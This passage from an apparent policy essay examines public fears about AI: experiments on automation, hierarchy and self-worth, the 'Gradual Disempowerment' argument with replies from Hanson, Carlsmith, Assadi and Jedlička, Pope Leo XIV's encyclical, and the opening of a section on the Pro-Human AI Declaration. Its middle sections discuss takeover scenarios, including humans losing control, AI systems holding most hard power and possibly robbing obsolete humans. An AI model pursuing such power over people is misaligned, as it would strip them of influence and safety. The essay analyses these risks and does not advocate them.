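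The last of the three experiments is the most relevant to policy. Participants watched a video of robots that either performed tasks well or struggled with them, and then read an invented essay about society. Capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy among people who read that society was disordered and had no adequate laws for AI, but had no significant effect on people who read that strong laws were ready to deal with the ethical problems. Credible rules might therefore reduce the effects of fear even before they deliver any benefits. However, citizens would have to believe in the rules without being given a researcher's essay, and many Americans do not trust their government to help workers displaced by AI.

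Feng Yu, one of the psychologists, pointed out that people in China may also accept hierarchy more readily than people elsewhere. If the effect does occur in other countries, it will be harder to tell whether an arrangement is acceptable, because frightened people might agree to an unequal one when its fixed ranks reassure them, and then reject it once they feel secure.

These experiments concern rank. *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) comes closer to studying disagreements about values, although it does not deal with AI. Across several studies, people who felt threatened, for instance by nuclear contamination, had more negative attitudes towards people with opposing opinions. A reduced sense of personal control again helped to explain this. If the threat of AI has the same effect, religious and secular groups would think worse of each other while negotiating.

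### Human distinctiveness and self-worth

People also respond to capable machines by changing their idea of what it means to be human. In the Stanford experiment by Santoro and Monin, reading about AI led people to put more weight on traits that machines seem to lack, such as morality and relationships. Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 people, reported in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*. Participants who saw robots as having agency, roughly the capacity to decide and act for themselves, considered agency less important to being human.

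Both responses keep humans distinct from machines, but the second could be harmful. People who decide that running their own lives is not an essential part of being human may object less when AI systems start to make decisions for them. Answering a rating scale is very different from giving up political control, though, and none of these experiments tested whether people would do that.

A stronger emphasis on morality might not help groups agree, even though almost everyone values it. The translator's congregation and her secular neighbours could both come to believe that morality is what makes people human and still disagree about abortion or the Sabbath. They might even find compromise harder, because giving way on a moral question would feel like giving up part of their humanity.

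*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people preferred other workers to lose their jobs to humans rather than robots, but preferred to lose their own job to a robot. Being replaced by a robot was less of a threat to their sense of self-worth, so the common assumption that it is especially humiliating is not generally true. However, they saw it as a greater threat to their economic future.

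The likely reason is that people judge themselves against other people. If the translator loses a client to another translator, she has to wonder what her rival does better. If she loses the client to a machine that outperforms every translator, the loss reflects less on her. But her prospects are worse, because the machine can do her job for every client at once, whereas she could try to win clients back from a human rival.

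This result weakens the idea that being replaced by a machine hurts mainly because it is humiliating. For many workers, the more urgent problem may be that their skills no longer earn a living anywhere, and an income or a realistic new career would help more with that than reassurance about their worth. The result also resembles the gap in opinion polls between people's fears for society and for themselves. The translator may oppose the automation of other people's jobs, even though she would find it less insulting to lose her own job to a machine than to a human rival.

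The comparison could become more painful as machines become more like people. A worker in 2019 probably imagined a robot arm or office software. A translator whose clients say a chatbot captures the feeling of a poem better than she does may compare herself with it much as she would with a colleague.

### Autonomy, sentience and support for bans

In the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, descriptions of autonomy made people more afraid of AI but no more willing to ban it. Pauketat and colleagues also tested the effect of sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). They tested it by itself in one experiment and together with autonomy in two others.

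The participants took in what they read. In the first experiment, they rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 if the text described it as autonomous and at 12 if it did not. But the text's effect on their fear of AI in general was smaller in the larger samples. Going by the reported statistics, it was 0.28 standard deviations among the 254 people in the first experiment, about 0.24 among 741 people and about 0.11 among 1,451.

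Such small increases in fear make the lack of an effect on policy views less surprising. In the largest experiment, fear and support for bans had a correlation of 0.58. Even if this correlation arose entirely because fear increases support, an increase of 0.11 in fear would raise support by only about 0.06 of a standard deviation, and detecting that reliably would require several thousand more participants. The experiments therefore do not rule out that people who become much more afraid, for example after losing a job, would change their political views.

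The results for sentience were inconsistent. In an experiment with 256 people, describing Corion as sentient increased both fear and support for bans by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the next experiment, it had no effect on fear and slightly reduced support for bans, and in the largest experiment it affected neither. One possible reason is that participants in the first of these experiments had no separate information about Corion's autonomy. Those who read that it had feelings also assumed that it could act for itself, and they may have feared its autonomy rather than its sentience.

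People who read about an autonomous Corion were also more likely to say that AI systems deserved respect and fair treatment, and descriptions of sentience generally had the same effect. People can therefore become both more afraid of AI and more concerned about its treatment.

Pauketat and colleagues suggested that the results for sentience might also have changed because they ran the third experiment after the launch of ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys from before and after that launch, of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. The share of answers rating the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The researchers warned that studies from before the boom had quickly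 become outdated.

That warning applies to the studies by Jackson, Gamez-Djokic, Granulo and their colleagues, which all appeared before capable chatbots existed. Even the newer experiments from China mostly use robots that move boxes or threaten human jobs, and Yu acknowledged that his team may have blurred the difference between robots and AI. A chatbot has no body to mark it as an outsider, and it can hold a sympathetic conversation.

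More human-like machines may not make people feel closer to each other. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five studies with physical robots and disembodied agents. When the machines seemed more human, people saw other humans as more machine-like and became more willing to accept the mistreatment of employees. In a further study, described in the paper's *Methodological Details Appendix*, people who encountered AI agents that looked very human also gave less to charity. Jackson and colleagues' hope rested on the contrast between humans and robots, which weakens as AI systems learn to behave like people.

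## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

Polls measure how many people expect to lose their purpose or their place because of AI, but not whether they are right. The most developed argument that they might be right is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several co-authors. Most earlier warnings about AI taking power described a system that turns on its makers and seizes control quickly. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their civilisation without such a revolt, because firms, governments and families would each keep choosing machines that do a job better or more cheaply than a person.

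### Why institutions have served people

Nobody fully controls a national economy, a culture or a state, yet new technology has usually left people better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is because these systems could not run without large numbers of people, so whoever ran them had to keep people fed, educated and at least partly satisfied. AI could reduce that dependence by supplying what only people used to supply.

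| System | What it has needed from people | What AI could supply | How the system could drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and spending | AI workers, and demand from automated firms | Firms produce more for one another and less for households |
| Culture | Writers, teachers, parents and believers | AI-made content, tutors and companions | Ideas spread even if they harm the people who hold them |
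| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices and forces | Governments have less reason to listen to citizens |

These systems also keep one another in check, so a loss in one can spread to the rest. Suppose voters want a law to keep people in work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If that delays the law, they replace more workers, earn more and have more to spend next time. Specialists can easily overlook this. An economist may expect the state to tax the gains and share them out, and a political scientist may expect an alert public to keep the state honest, without either noticing that both safeguards are weakening.

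Kulveit and colleagues concluded that the loss of influence could be global and permanent. It might end in extinction, since keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that others could want. They wrote that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

Dependence on people can't fully explain why institutions treat them well. Slaveholders in the American South depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and treated them brutally. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse, as strikers do. On the other hand, most rich countries support people with severe disabilities who will never work or serve in an army, because relatives, voters and courts insist on it. If AI ended institutions' dependence on people, it would remove one reason to treat them well, but affection, moral conviction and law would remain. Those have protected many minorities whom a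 working majority could afford to support, but never nearly everyone at once.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how well institutions serve people today. If they do so less well than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, society may already lack the means to notice and correct a gradual loss of human influence. That would make the danger more pressing. It would also weaken the argument that institutions serve people because they need them, since institutions would already be neglecting people they still need.

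### A state that no longer lives on wages

Suppose a country's government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from wages and wage earners' spending and $20 billion from company profits. Twenty years later, AI systems do most of the work, and the government collects $200 billion, $180 billion from a few automated firms and only $20 billion from wages. With twice the revenue, it may well give its citizens more than before.

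The government's reasons to listen to its citizens have changed, though. A year-long strike by half the workforce would once have cost it at least 40 per cent of its revenue, and now it would cost about 5 per cent. If one firm pays a third of the tax on automated profits and threatens to move abroad, the government could lose 30 per cent of its revenue. Schools and hospitals used to partly pay for themselves, because educated and healthy workers pay more tax, but now they are mostly an expense. If machines also do the work of police officers and soldiers, ministers no longer have to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd.

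These figures leave out elections. Ministers in a democracy still need votes to stay in office, and citizens who live on a public income may watch the government more closely than before. But rulers sometimes cancel elections or ban their opponents, and the difficulty of governing people who refuse to work, pay taxes or obey helps deter them. In the automated country, governing such people is much easier, so rulers have less reason to respect the right to vote. Much then depends on the courts and on whether the people in office want to abuse their position.

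Citizens could also keep every formal right and still lose influence. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes institutions that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it. Each time, people get worse at judging, until they lack the expertise and standing to contest what an AI system decides. They can still vote, but voting no longer determines the decisions that matter. Power already survives in name only in Britain, where the tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs but the King neither sets the taxes nor decides how to spend them.

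Oil states are a partial comparison. Several Gulf monarchies get much of their revenue from oil and gas, spend generously on their citizens and give them little say in who governs, which shows that people can be comfortable without much influence. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about how far oil itself makes governments less accountable, since many oil states were already autocracies. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, which is encouraging for today's democracies. The comparison may also understate the risk, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and companies cannot threaten to move an oilfield abroad.

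### How values could drift

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture. People are always producing songs, sermons, jokes and rules for raising children, and some of these spread while others die out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, credits them with the important point that cultures have until now had to keep their members economically productive, and therefore alive. A sect that forbade its members to work would soon run out of food. Once machines do the work, a way of life that leaves people idle or isolated can spread even if its members produce nothing.

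AI would also change who makes culture and who selects it. AI systems could write most of what people read and watch, and other AI systems could decide who sees what, based on what holds attention or earns money. Children would take their questions to AI tutors, and developers would train new systems partly on what older ones had produced. Values could then change greatly without anyone deciding that the change was good. The translator's congregation might pay for a tutor that teaches its faith, but its children might still leave the congregation because they preferred the more entertaining tutor their friends used.

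*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that this would happen as long as people had much more money than AI systems, because producers have to please whoever pays. But people get many of their wants from their culture, so whoever produces most of that culture also influences what they will pay for.

However, producing the most content may not be enough to win an audience. The French court read Voltaire even though he mocked the powerful, partly because few writers were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, every side can have it, and readers can choose the side whose message they like. That would partly protect values people already hold. It would help religious communities less, because they have to persuade children who do not yet hold their values.

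### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson objects that values would drift without AI too. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that people can adopt very different cultures, that cultures have changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values we find alien, and the change may be so fast that we have to live alongside them while they hold more power than we do. He doubts that it matters much whether those descendants are made of metal or flesh. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he urges people to free their "artificial descendants" to choose what they will become.

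Hanson believes that most people have always feared change and would have voted against most of the changes behind the modern world if they had seen them coming. For example, he says people rejected nuclear energy fifty years ago because they could picture that future unusually clearly. He thinks chatbots have now given people a similarly clear view of a future with AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the fear of AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change made worse by ignorance.

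Hanson (2025) made a related point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligence would kill everyone. He paraphrases them as saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how it evolved or was trained. But human minds evolved too, he argues, so the same premise would give us a reason to fear our great-grandchildren.

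The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assesses this reply in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks). Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us because developers will design them for jobs that people do now. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't support this claim well enough, since a system can fit into the human economy without sharing human values. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that laws protecting people will still hold when AI systems have most of the hard power.

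Carlsmith takes the point about human drift more seriously and calls it "important and uncomfortable", but he doesn't think it should reassure anyone. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, he sees that as a reason to steer the future more firmly. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not bind us to their values. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad of the changes once they had heard the reasons for them. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery, but if we could convince him that he was wrong, he would approve of its abolition by his own standards.

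Carlsmith's test distinguishes two ways the translator's children could leave the faith. They could reject it after hearing the arguments on both sides, or they could drift away because a tutor built to hold their attention never let the subject come up. She would grieve in both cases, but she could fairly say that nobody had given her tradition a hearing only in the second. Protecting the tradition too well risks value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change it. Carlsmith thinks people can steer the future without locking in values, as long as they leave room for moral progress they would endorse on reflection, but he says he is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people.

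### Can the law protect people nobody needs?

Hanson would rely on law instead of shared values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares life among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and wants low prices and neighbours who respect her property, but she need not care much what the locals believe. He argues that people could live comfortably on their investments if robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves.

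Guive Assadi argues in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AI systems with property of their own would come to rely on the property system, so they would not undermine it by robbing or killing people. An AI system that helped to rob obsolete humans might also fear being robbed next. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that governments could tax assets held by AI systems and share the money with displaced workers or with everyone, and that people would keep the power to vote and regulate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will come from capital and go to the humans who own it. If they do earn wages, competition may push wages down to what the systems cost to run, or governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. It concedes that economic power would end up concentrated among relatively few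 humans.

This objection is serious because pensioners show that people can live securely on what they own or what the law owes them. But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Hanson's robots may have neither reason to care about retired humans. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on a pension cannot replace it. People would therefore become more dependent on the state while its need for them declined.

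Assadi's argument has another gap, because a legal system can protect some owners and rob others. European settlers in North America had secure title to their land even though their governments had taken it from Indigenous peoples. For the argument to hold, AI systems would have to find it hard to draw a similar line between humans and themselves. Hanson himself admits that a peaceful retirement is "far from assured" if the new world goes through a thousand years of cultural change in a decade.

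Living among more powerful beings with different values is not always bad for the weaker party. A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays pointed out that population growth reduces each person's share of power, yet few people would be better off if the Earth had 800 million inhabitants instead of 8 billion. The reader conceded that AI could be different if the systems were warlike, stayed outside human culture or united against people. Carlsmith thinks people should expect poor treatment if agents indifferent to them hold nearly all the power. The two positions are compatible, and the outcome depends on how indifferent the AI systems are and how well they work together.

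Ownership helps only people who own assets, and the translator has no shares. She would live on tax-funded payments, so her safety would again depend on the government. The law can probably prevent poverty for as long as the state remains responsive to its citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the state would. The law also cannot make anyone need her, and whether an income can replace being needed is a separate question.

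### Advisers and competition

People might defend themselves with their own AI. If every citizen had an aligned adviser, meaning one that reliably did what she wanted, it could manage her savings, read proposed laws and warn her before she gave up something important. The translator would then be at less of a disadvantage against a company's lawyers.

However, good advice doesn't solve a problem that people create together. An AI adviser could truthfully tell a hospital director that replacing staff with AI would weaken everyone's influence in the long run, and still recommend it because the hospital would otherwise lose patients to its rivals. A ministry's AI system might serve the ministry's interests rather than the public's. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones, and they might do the same with AI advisers. The most promising use of these advisers may be to help rivals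 negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps to them.

How much agreement people would need depends on how strong the competition is. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people with AI to lose out to those who don't. This is most plausible for armies and for companies that compete on price to sell the same product. It is less plausible where customers specifically want a human, as many congregations want a human preacher. Governments have restrained competition before, for instance by banning child labour, which employers had found profitable. A country can enforce a ban on automation at home, but it cannot stop a foreign rival from automating, and communities within a country face a similar problem with their neighbours.

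### The public as a force of its own

Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They thought coordination would be hard, because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this picture of society is far too passive. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who organise against a change because they dislike where it is going.

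He gives several reasons to expect them. People respond to what they believe is happening, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by panicking, so companies could face a backlash over lay-offs that AI did not cause. Workers have resisted machines before, as when English labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Signs of resistance to AI already include strikes by writers, hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt training data. Many of the workers at risk today are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

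Jedlička expects the conflict to reach into private life. He cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which, within days, children formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak, and turned to the robots for security while separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such attachments may defend AI systems politically. Others may feel restricted by the same systems and rebel, which psychologists call reactance. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", including workers who depend on the industry, facing a movement of "anti-AI radicals". He expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China, because their institutions differ.

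His term "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI disrupts society enough to change how the technology develops, possibly before it exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be false because people acted on it.

History offers some support for both sides. English kings lost power through open conflict. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, and it took another revolution to settle the conflict. This counts against the idea that people with power lose it without noticing. The Luddites also noticed what was happening to them and fought back, but the government crushed them. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that a gradual decline could go on for a long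 time before sudden unrest interrupts it. He offers no probabilities, so his critique gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but doesn't show that people would win.

Timing may matter more than either side acknowledges. Strikes, tax revolts and soldiers' refusals to obey orders work best while institutions still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so people have a better chance if they resist early than if they wait until the loss is obvious. But in the experiments on automation, some frightened people turned against immigrants or came to prefer a strict hierarchy, and neither response would help citizens keep their influence.

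### Which fears the argument supports

The argument gives the most support to fears about citizenship. A government that promises an income to people it does not need can keep paying for decades, but the recipients would have few ways to make it do so. The translator therefore has good reason to doubt that the money will still arrive in twenty years, even if every minister today is sincere. Americans who like their own chatbots but fear for society are also being consistent, because each decision to use a machine can benefit the person who makes it, while many such decisions together can leave people with less influence.

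The argument gives much less reason to expect mass unemployment soon. Kulveit and colleagues describe what would follow if machines outcompeted people in almost every role, including the new jobs that growth creates. That could take a long time or never happen. The argument also has little bearing on whether a capable machine makes humans less special, since a person could lose all political influence and still have a family and a congregation that need her.

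On values, the argument supports the fear that the pursuit of attention and profit will change what people believe without anyone choosing the result. It does not show that every departure from their grandparents' beliefs is a loss, and Hanson is right to be suspicious of people's first reactions to such changes.

Bans on AI that seems conscious or acts on its own would leave most of this danger, because perfectly obedient tools could also end employers' and governments' dependence on people. A plan based on this argument would give people some power that does not depend on their usefulness, such as ownership or a veto that a government could not easily take away. People would be in a much better position to demand that power while employers and governments still need them.

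## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and human worth

Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop looking after people they no longer need. Pope Leo XIV starts instead from the belief that nobody's worth ever came from being needed. He sets this out in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity", 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, that runs to more than 42,000 words.

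Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended workers' rights during the Industrial Revolution and criticised both unrestricted capitalism and revolutionary socialism. The Vatican released the new encyclical on 25 May. Rowlands (2026), the theologian who helped to launch it, says in *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* that popes had written about technology before, but never with AI as the central subject.

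In paragraph 1, Leo says humanity is choosing between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city. In the Book of Genesis, people try to build a tower to heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) describes the modern tower as a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points.

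### Why a machine cannot take away a person's worth

The core of the argument, in chapter two on the foundations of Catholic social teaching, is that God made every human being in his own image. This is true of everyone equally, whether they are clever, productive, ill or old. A surgeon and a man with advanced dementia therefore have equal dignity. When a machine translates better than a human translator, the price of a translation falls, but the translator's worth stays the same.

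Leo contrasts this with a way of thinking in which efficiency becomes the standard for everything. Technology then "begins to dictate what matters and what can be discarded", as quoted in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish). *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes the view he rejects as one in which people have to justify being alive through profit, production or the delight they give others. People who hold that view have good reason to fear a machine that is more profitable and more delightful than they are.

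This would hold even if a machine could do everything a person can, so it answers the fear for human distinctiveness better than stressing the traits that machines lack, as people did in the Stanford experiment. The Pope also describes how humans differ from machines. The Immanent Frame's *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* summarises the Church's answer: humans have bodies, relationships, feelings and a conscience, and these bring vulnerability, failure and death. If engineers one day built a machine with feelings, Catholics would have to ask what they owed it, but humans would have no less dignity.

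The argument helps much less against gradual disempowerment. Dignity gives other people a reason to treat someone well, but it doesn't give her the means to make them. For centuries Christians believed that God had made everyone in his image, yet many of them owned slaves, and in 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to force non-Christians into perpetual servitude. A government could likewise affirm the equal dignity of all its citizens each year while also cutting their public income each year. Leo's principle would give the citizens grounds to complain, but they would still need votes, courts or allies to get the money back.

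### Why losing work is still a loss

Leo also teaches that work is a fundamental good for the person, and he devotes part of chapter four to its value and to the problem of unemployment. This at first seems to contradict the rest of his teaching, because it could imply that people without work lack part of their humanity.

The contradiction disappears once we separate a person's worth from how well her life is going. Someone who goes blind has the same worth as before but has lost something important. The translator who loses her clients likewise keeps her dignity but loses something of real value. Most Americans in the Elon centre's August survey thought people would lose their purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. Leo could agree that people would lose their purpose and would *feel* less dignified, while insisting that the feeling of lost dignity was mistaken.

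The encyclical can reassure people that they matter, but not that becoming irrelevant at work is harmless. How much they would lose depends on what makes work good. In 1981, John Paul II distinguished what work produces from its effect on the person doing it, and considered the effect more important. A translator could keep translating poems after a machine does it better, and she would still be exercising patience and skill. If that effect is the main good of work, AI leaves most of the good intact, and unpaid work such as raising children provides it too. But if much of the good lies in doing something another person needs, translating poems that nobody asked for is a poor replacement for her old work.

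This puts Leo politically closer to the American automation commission of 1966, which planned for public jobs, than to the committee of 1964. A public income might protect people's dignity by keeping them fed and housed. But someone who believes that work is a fundamental good has to ask what those people would do all day, whatever the evidence shows about how people fare on an income without work.

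When machines do a job better, governments that try to preserve it must choose between accepting worse results and paying for work nobody needs. If a machine diagnoses cancer more accurately than a doctor, patients may die because the doctor is kept in charge. If a government department pays a translator for texts it then throws away, finding out would probably humiliate her more than unemployment would. Preserving work makes most sense where people value the person doing it as well as the result, as in teaching, care and religious ministry.

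### What Leo asks of institutions

One of Leo's demands is that development slow down where people need time to adapt. This mainly addresses fears about income and rank. A 58-year-old translator can retire if her trade declines over ten years, but she has to start again as a beginner if she loses all her clients in one. A slower pace also gives schools and parents time to learn how AI tutors affect children, and it keeps workers in a strong bargaining position for longer. But it does not change the outcome of the transition, and foreign competition makes it hard for one country to slow down alone.

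Audits and appeals address the fear of losing agency. Suppose an AI system refuses the translator's daughter a place at a school. An auditor who examines thousands of decisions might discover that the system turns down children from religious primary schools unusually often, a pattern no single parent could see. An appeal lets the mother put her own case to an official who can reverse the decision. Both depend on people who understand the system well enough to overrule it. If officials have stopped making such decisions themselves, as Sahoo expects, they may confirm whatever the system decided.

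Leo also wants communities to take part in decisions about AI. Under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, larger bodies should leave to smaller ones whatever the smaller ones can do for themselves, and help them when they can't. A ministry that followed this principle might set safety standards for AI tutors and let schools and parents choose among the tutors. Rowlands describes the aim as moving decisions out of private boardrooms, where a few people settle the morality and the profits of new technologies. This demand best answers distrust, because people who helped make a rule have less reason to suspect it. But they need the power to refuse. If a company invites the congregation to a meeting and then installs the tutor anyway, the congregation will probably trust the company less than before.

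Leo's objection to making AI "more moral" bears most directly on the fear for values. He does not regard training a system to behave ethically as a solution if a few people decide what counts as ethical. Shafiabady and colleagues quote him as writing that AI "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". An AI tutor that is always kind and honest could still teach the translator's children that faith is a private hobby, because the people who trained it considered that position neutral.

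Every tutor conveys some values, since a child who asks whether lying is wrong will get some kind of answer. Leo's objection is therefore most useful as a demand about who decides those values. Letting every community choose its own tutor would protect minorities from a company's morality, but it would also let a cult train a tutor to keep children from leaving. An atheist might add that a few people define morality in the Catholic Church as well. Leo could reply that an adult can leave the Church but may not be able to avoid an AI system that her employer, her bank and her children's school all use. That reply is fair for adults, but children have little choice in either case.

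### Can people accept this without the theology?

People can accept the encyclical's practical demands without believing in God. An atheist who loses her benefits because of a computer error wants a way to appeal as much as a Catholic does. The claim about human worth is harder to separate from its theology. It rests on a passage in Genesis that Jews share, but to someone who thinks humans are the product of evolution alone, "God made us in his image" is no reason to accept it.

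Human rights law reaches much the same conclusion without it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", so they have this dignity before they have done anything useful. The Declaration also includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment. Like Leo, it treats work as important without making worth depend on it. During the drafting, Brazil proposed adding that God had created people in his image, but the final text does not mention God. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell how people of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Even so, eight countries abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

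AI makes it harder to avoid asking why people have worth. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known secular answer in 1785, when he wrote that whatever has a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while a person has dignity and no equivalent. This fits the fear of replacement, because a machine can replace a translator's service, which has a price, but not the translator herself. However, Kant based dignity on the ability to reason and to govern oneself by moral law. Newborn babies cannot do this, and some AI systems may one day do it better than most adults. On a strict reading, his theory would deny dignity to newborns and grant it to any such AI systems.

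Other secular philosophers base moral worth on the capacity to suffer, which includes babies but also many animals, and would include any AI system that could feel. Others reach Leo's conclusion without his theology by saying that being human is enough, but critics such as Peter Singer ask why membership of a species should matter morally. Leo's answer to Singer is available only to believers, while secular defenders of equal dignity have answers that more people can use, though each has a drawback. These disagreements may not matter much for a coexistence arrangement, because people can follow the same rule for different reasons, and religious signatories also supported the political Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026. They would start to matter if AI systems claimed rights of their own, because people's reasons would then lead them to different conclusions.

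Some of Leo's conclusions depend more on his faith. He rejects the transhumanist hope of using technology to overcome human limits, and Rowlands writes that the text does not treat those limits as things to despise. Someone who believes in eternal life with God may find it easier to accept ageing than someone who expects nothing after death. The second person could accept everything Leo wrote about audits and still want AI to find a drug that lets her live to 150.

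### Criticism and influence

Catholics disagreed about the encyclical from the start. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, found Leo's judgements measured. The conservative journal First Things called the text "sprawling" in *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, and others accused Leo of socialism. Catholic Answers' *Hot Takes on Pope Leo and AI* replied that the charge of socialism needed far more evidence, and that applying moral principles to AI was part of a pope's official teaching. Leo Magazine's *Magnifica Humanitas: The Encyclical That Almost Said No* found the writing impersonal and complained that both traditionalists and anti-clerical critics seemed more interested in confirming their existing beliefs than in AI. It also saw very little evidence for a rumour that an AI system had helped to write the text.

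Leo presented the encyclical in person, which popes do not usually do, on a panel that included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that by including him the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a technology giant. Olah told the audience that developers' incentives could distort their judgement and that they needed "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", according to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). That admission supports Leo's case against leaving morality to a few developers, but it was also good publicity for Anthropic and did not require the company to give anything up.

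ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) rejected the idea that Anthropic had influenced the Church's position, pointing out that some passages of the encyclical criticise firms like it. It argued that non-Catholics listened to the Pope because he had nothing to sell. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026), despite its title, praised the text as "extremely sensible" and contrasted it with the warnings of AI executives, which can also advertise how powerful their products are. If distrust makes the other fears worse, a speaker without a product has an advantage that no AI company can acquire, but risks losing some of it by sharing a stage with one.

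There is little evidence so far that the encyclical changed public opinion. Elon's survey about purpose ended a week before the release, and its August survey asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show a change. Three months after the release, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. But people who already shared Leo's worries could easily endorse it without changing their minds or their plans.

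The clearest institutional change was a new Vatican commission on AI. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026) reports that Leo formed it from seven Vatican institutions the day after he signed the encyclical. Catholic organisations run schools, hospitals and charities around the world. The Church cannot write safety standards or inspect data centres, but these organisations could insist on audits and appeals whenever they buy AI systems, without waiting for a government to act.

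*Rerum Novarum* had effects that nobody could have measured after five months. As Shafiabady and colleagues point out, the Australian judge H. B. Higgins drew on it in 1907, sixteen years after its publication, when he set out principles for a fair living wage. Higgins was the son of a Methodist minister, and he didn't need to accept the Pope's authority to find the argument useful. The High Court struck down the law behind his ruling a year later, but the idea of a living wage survived in Australian wage-setting for decades. Leo XIII's ideas spread while factories still needed workers, who could strike for the wages he said they deserved. If the AI transition is quick, Leo XIV's readers may be able to do this for much less than sixteen years.

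## The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Most of Leo's demands on companies and governments do not depend on a belief in God. A group of mostly American organisations that disagree about religion and most of politics tried to agree on demands of this kind, and on 4 March 2026 they published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which has no legal force. It has a preamble and 33 short principles, which range from specific ones, such as labelling AI-generated content, to broad ones, such as shared prosperity.

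### How the coalition formed

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technology since 2014, brought the coalition together. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who then started his own AI laboratory, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

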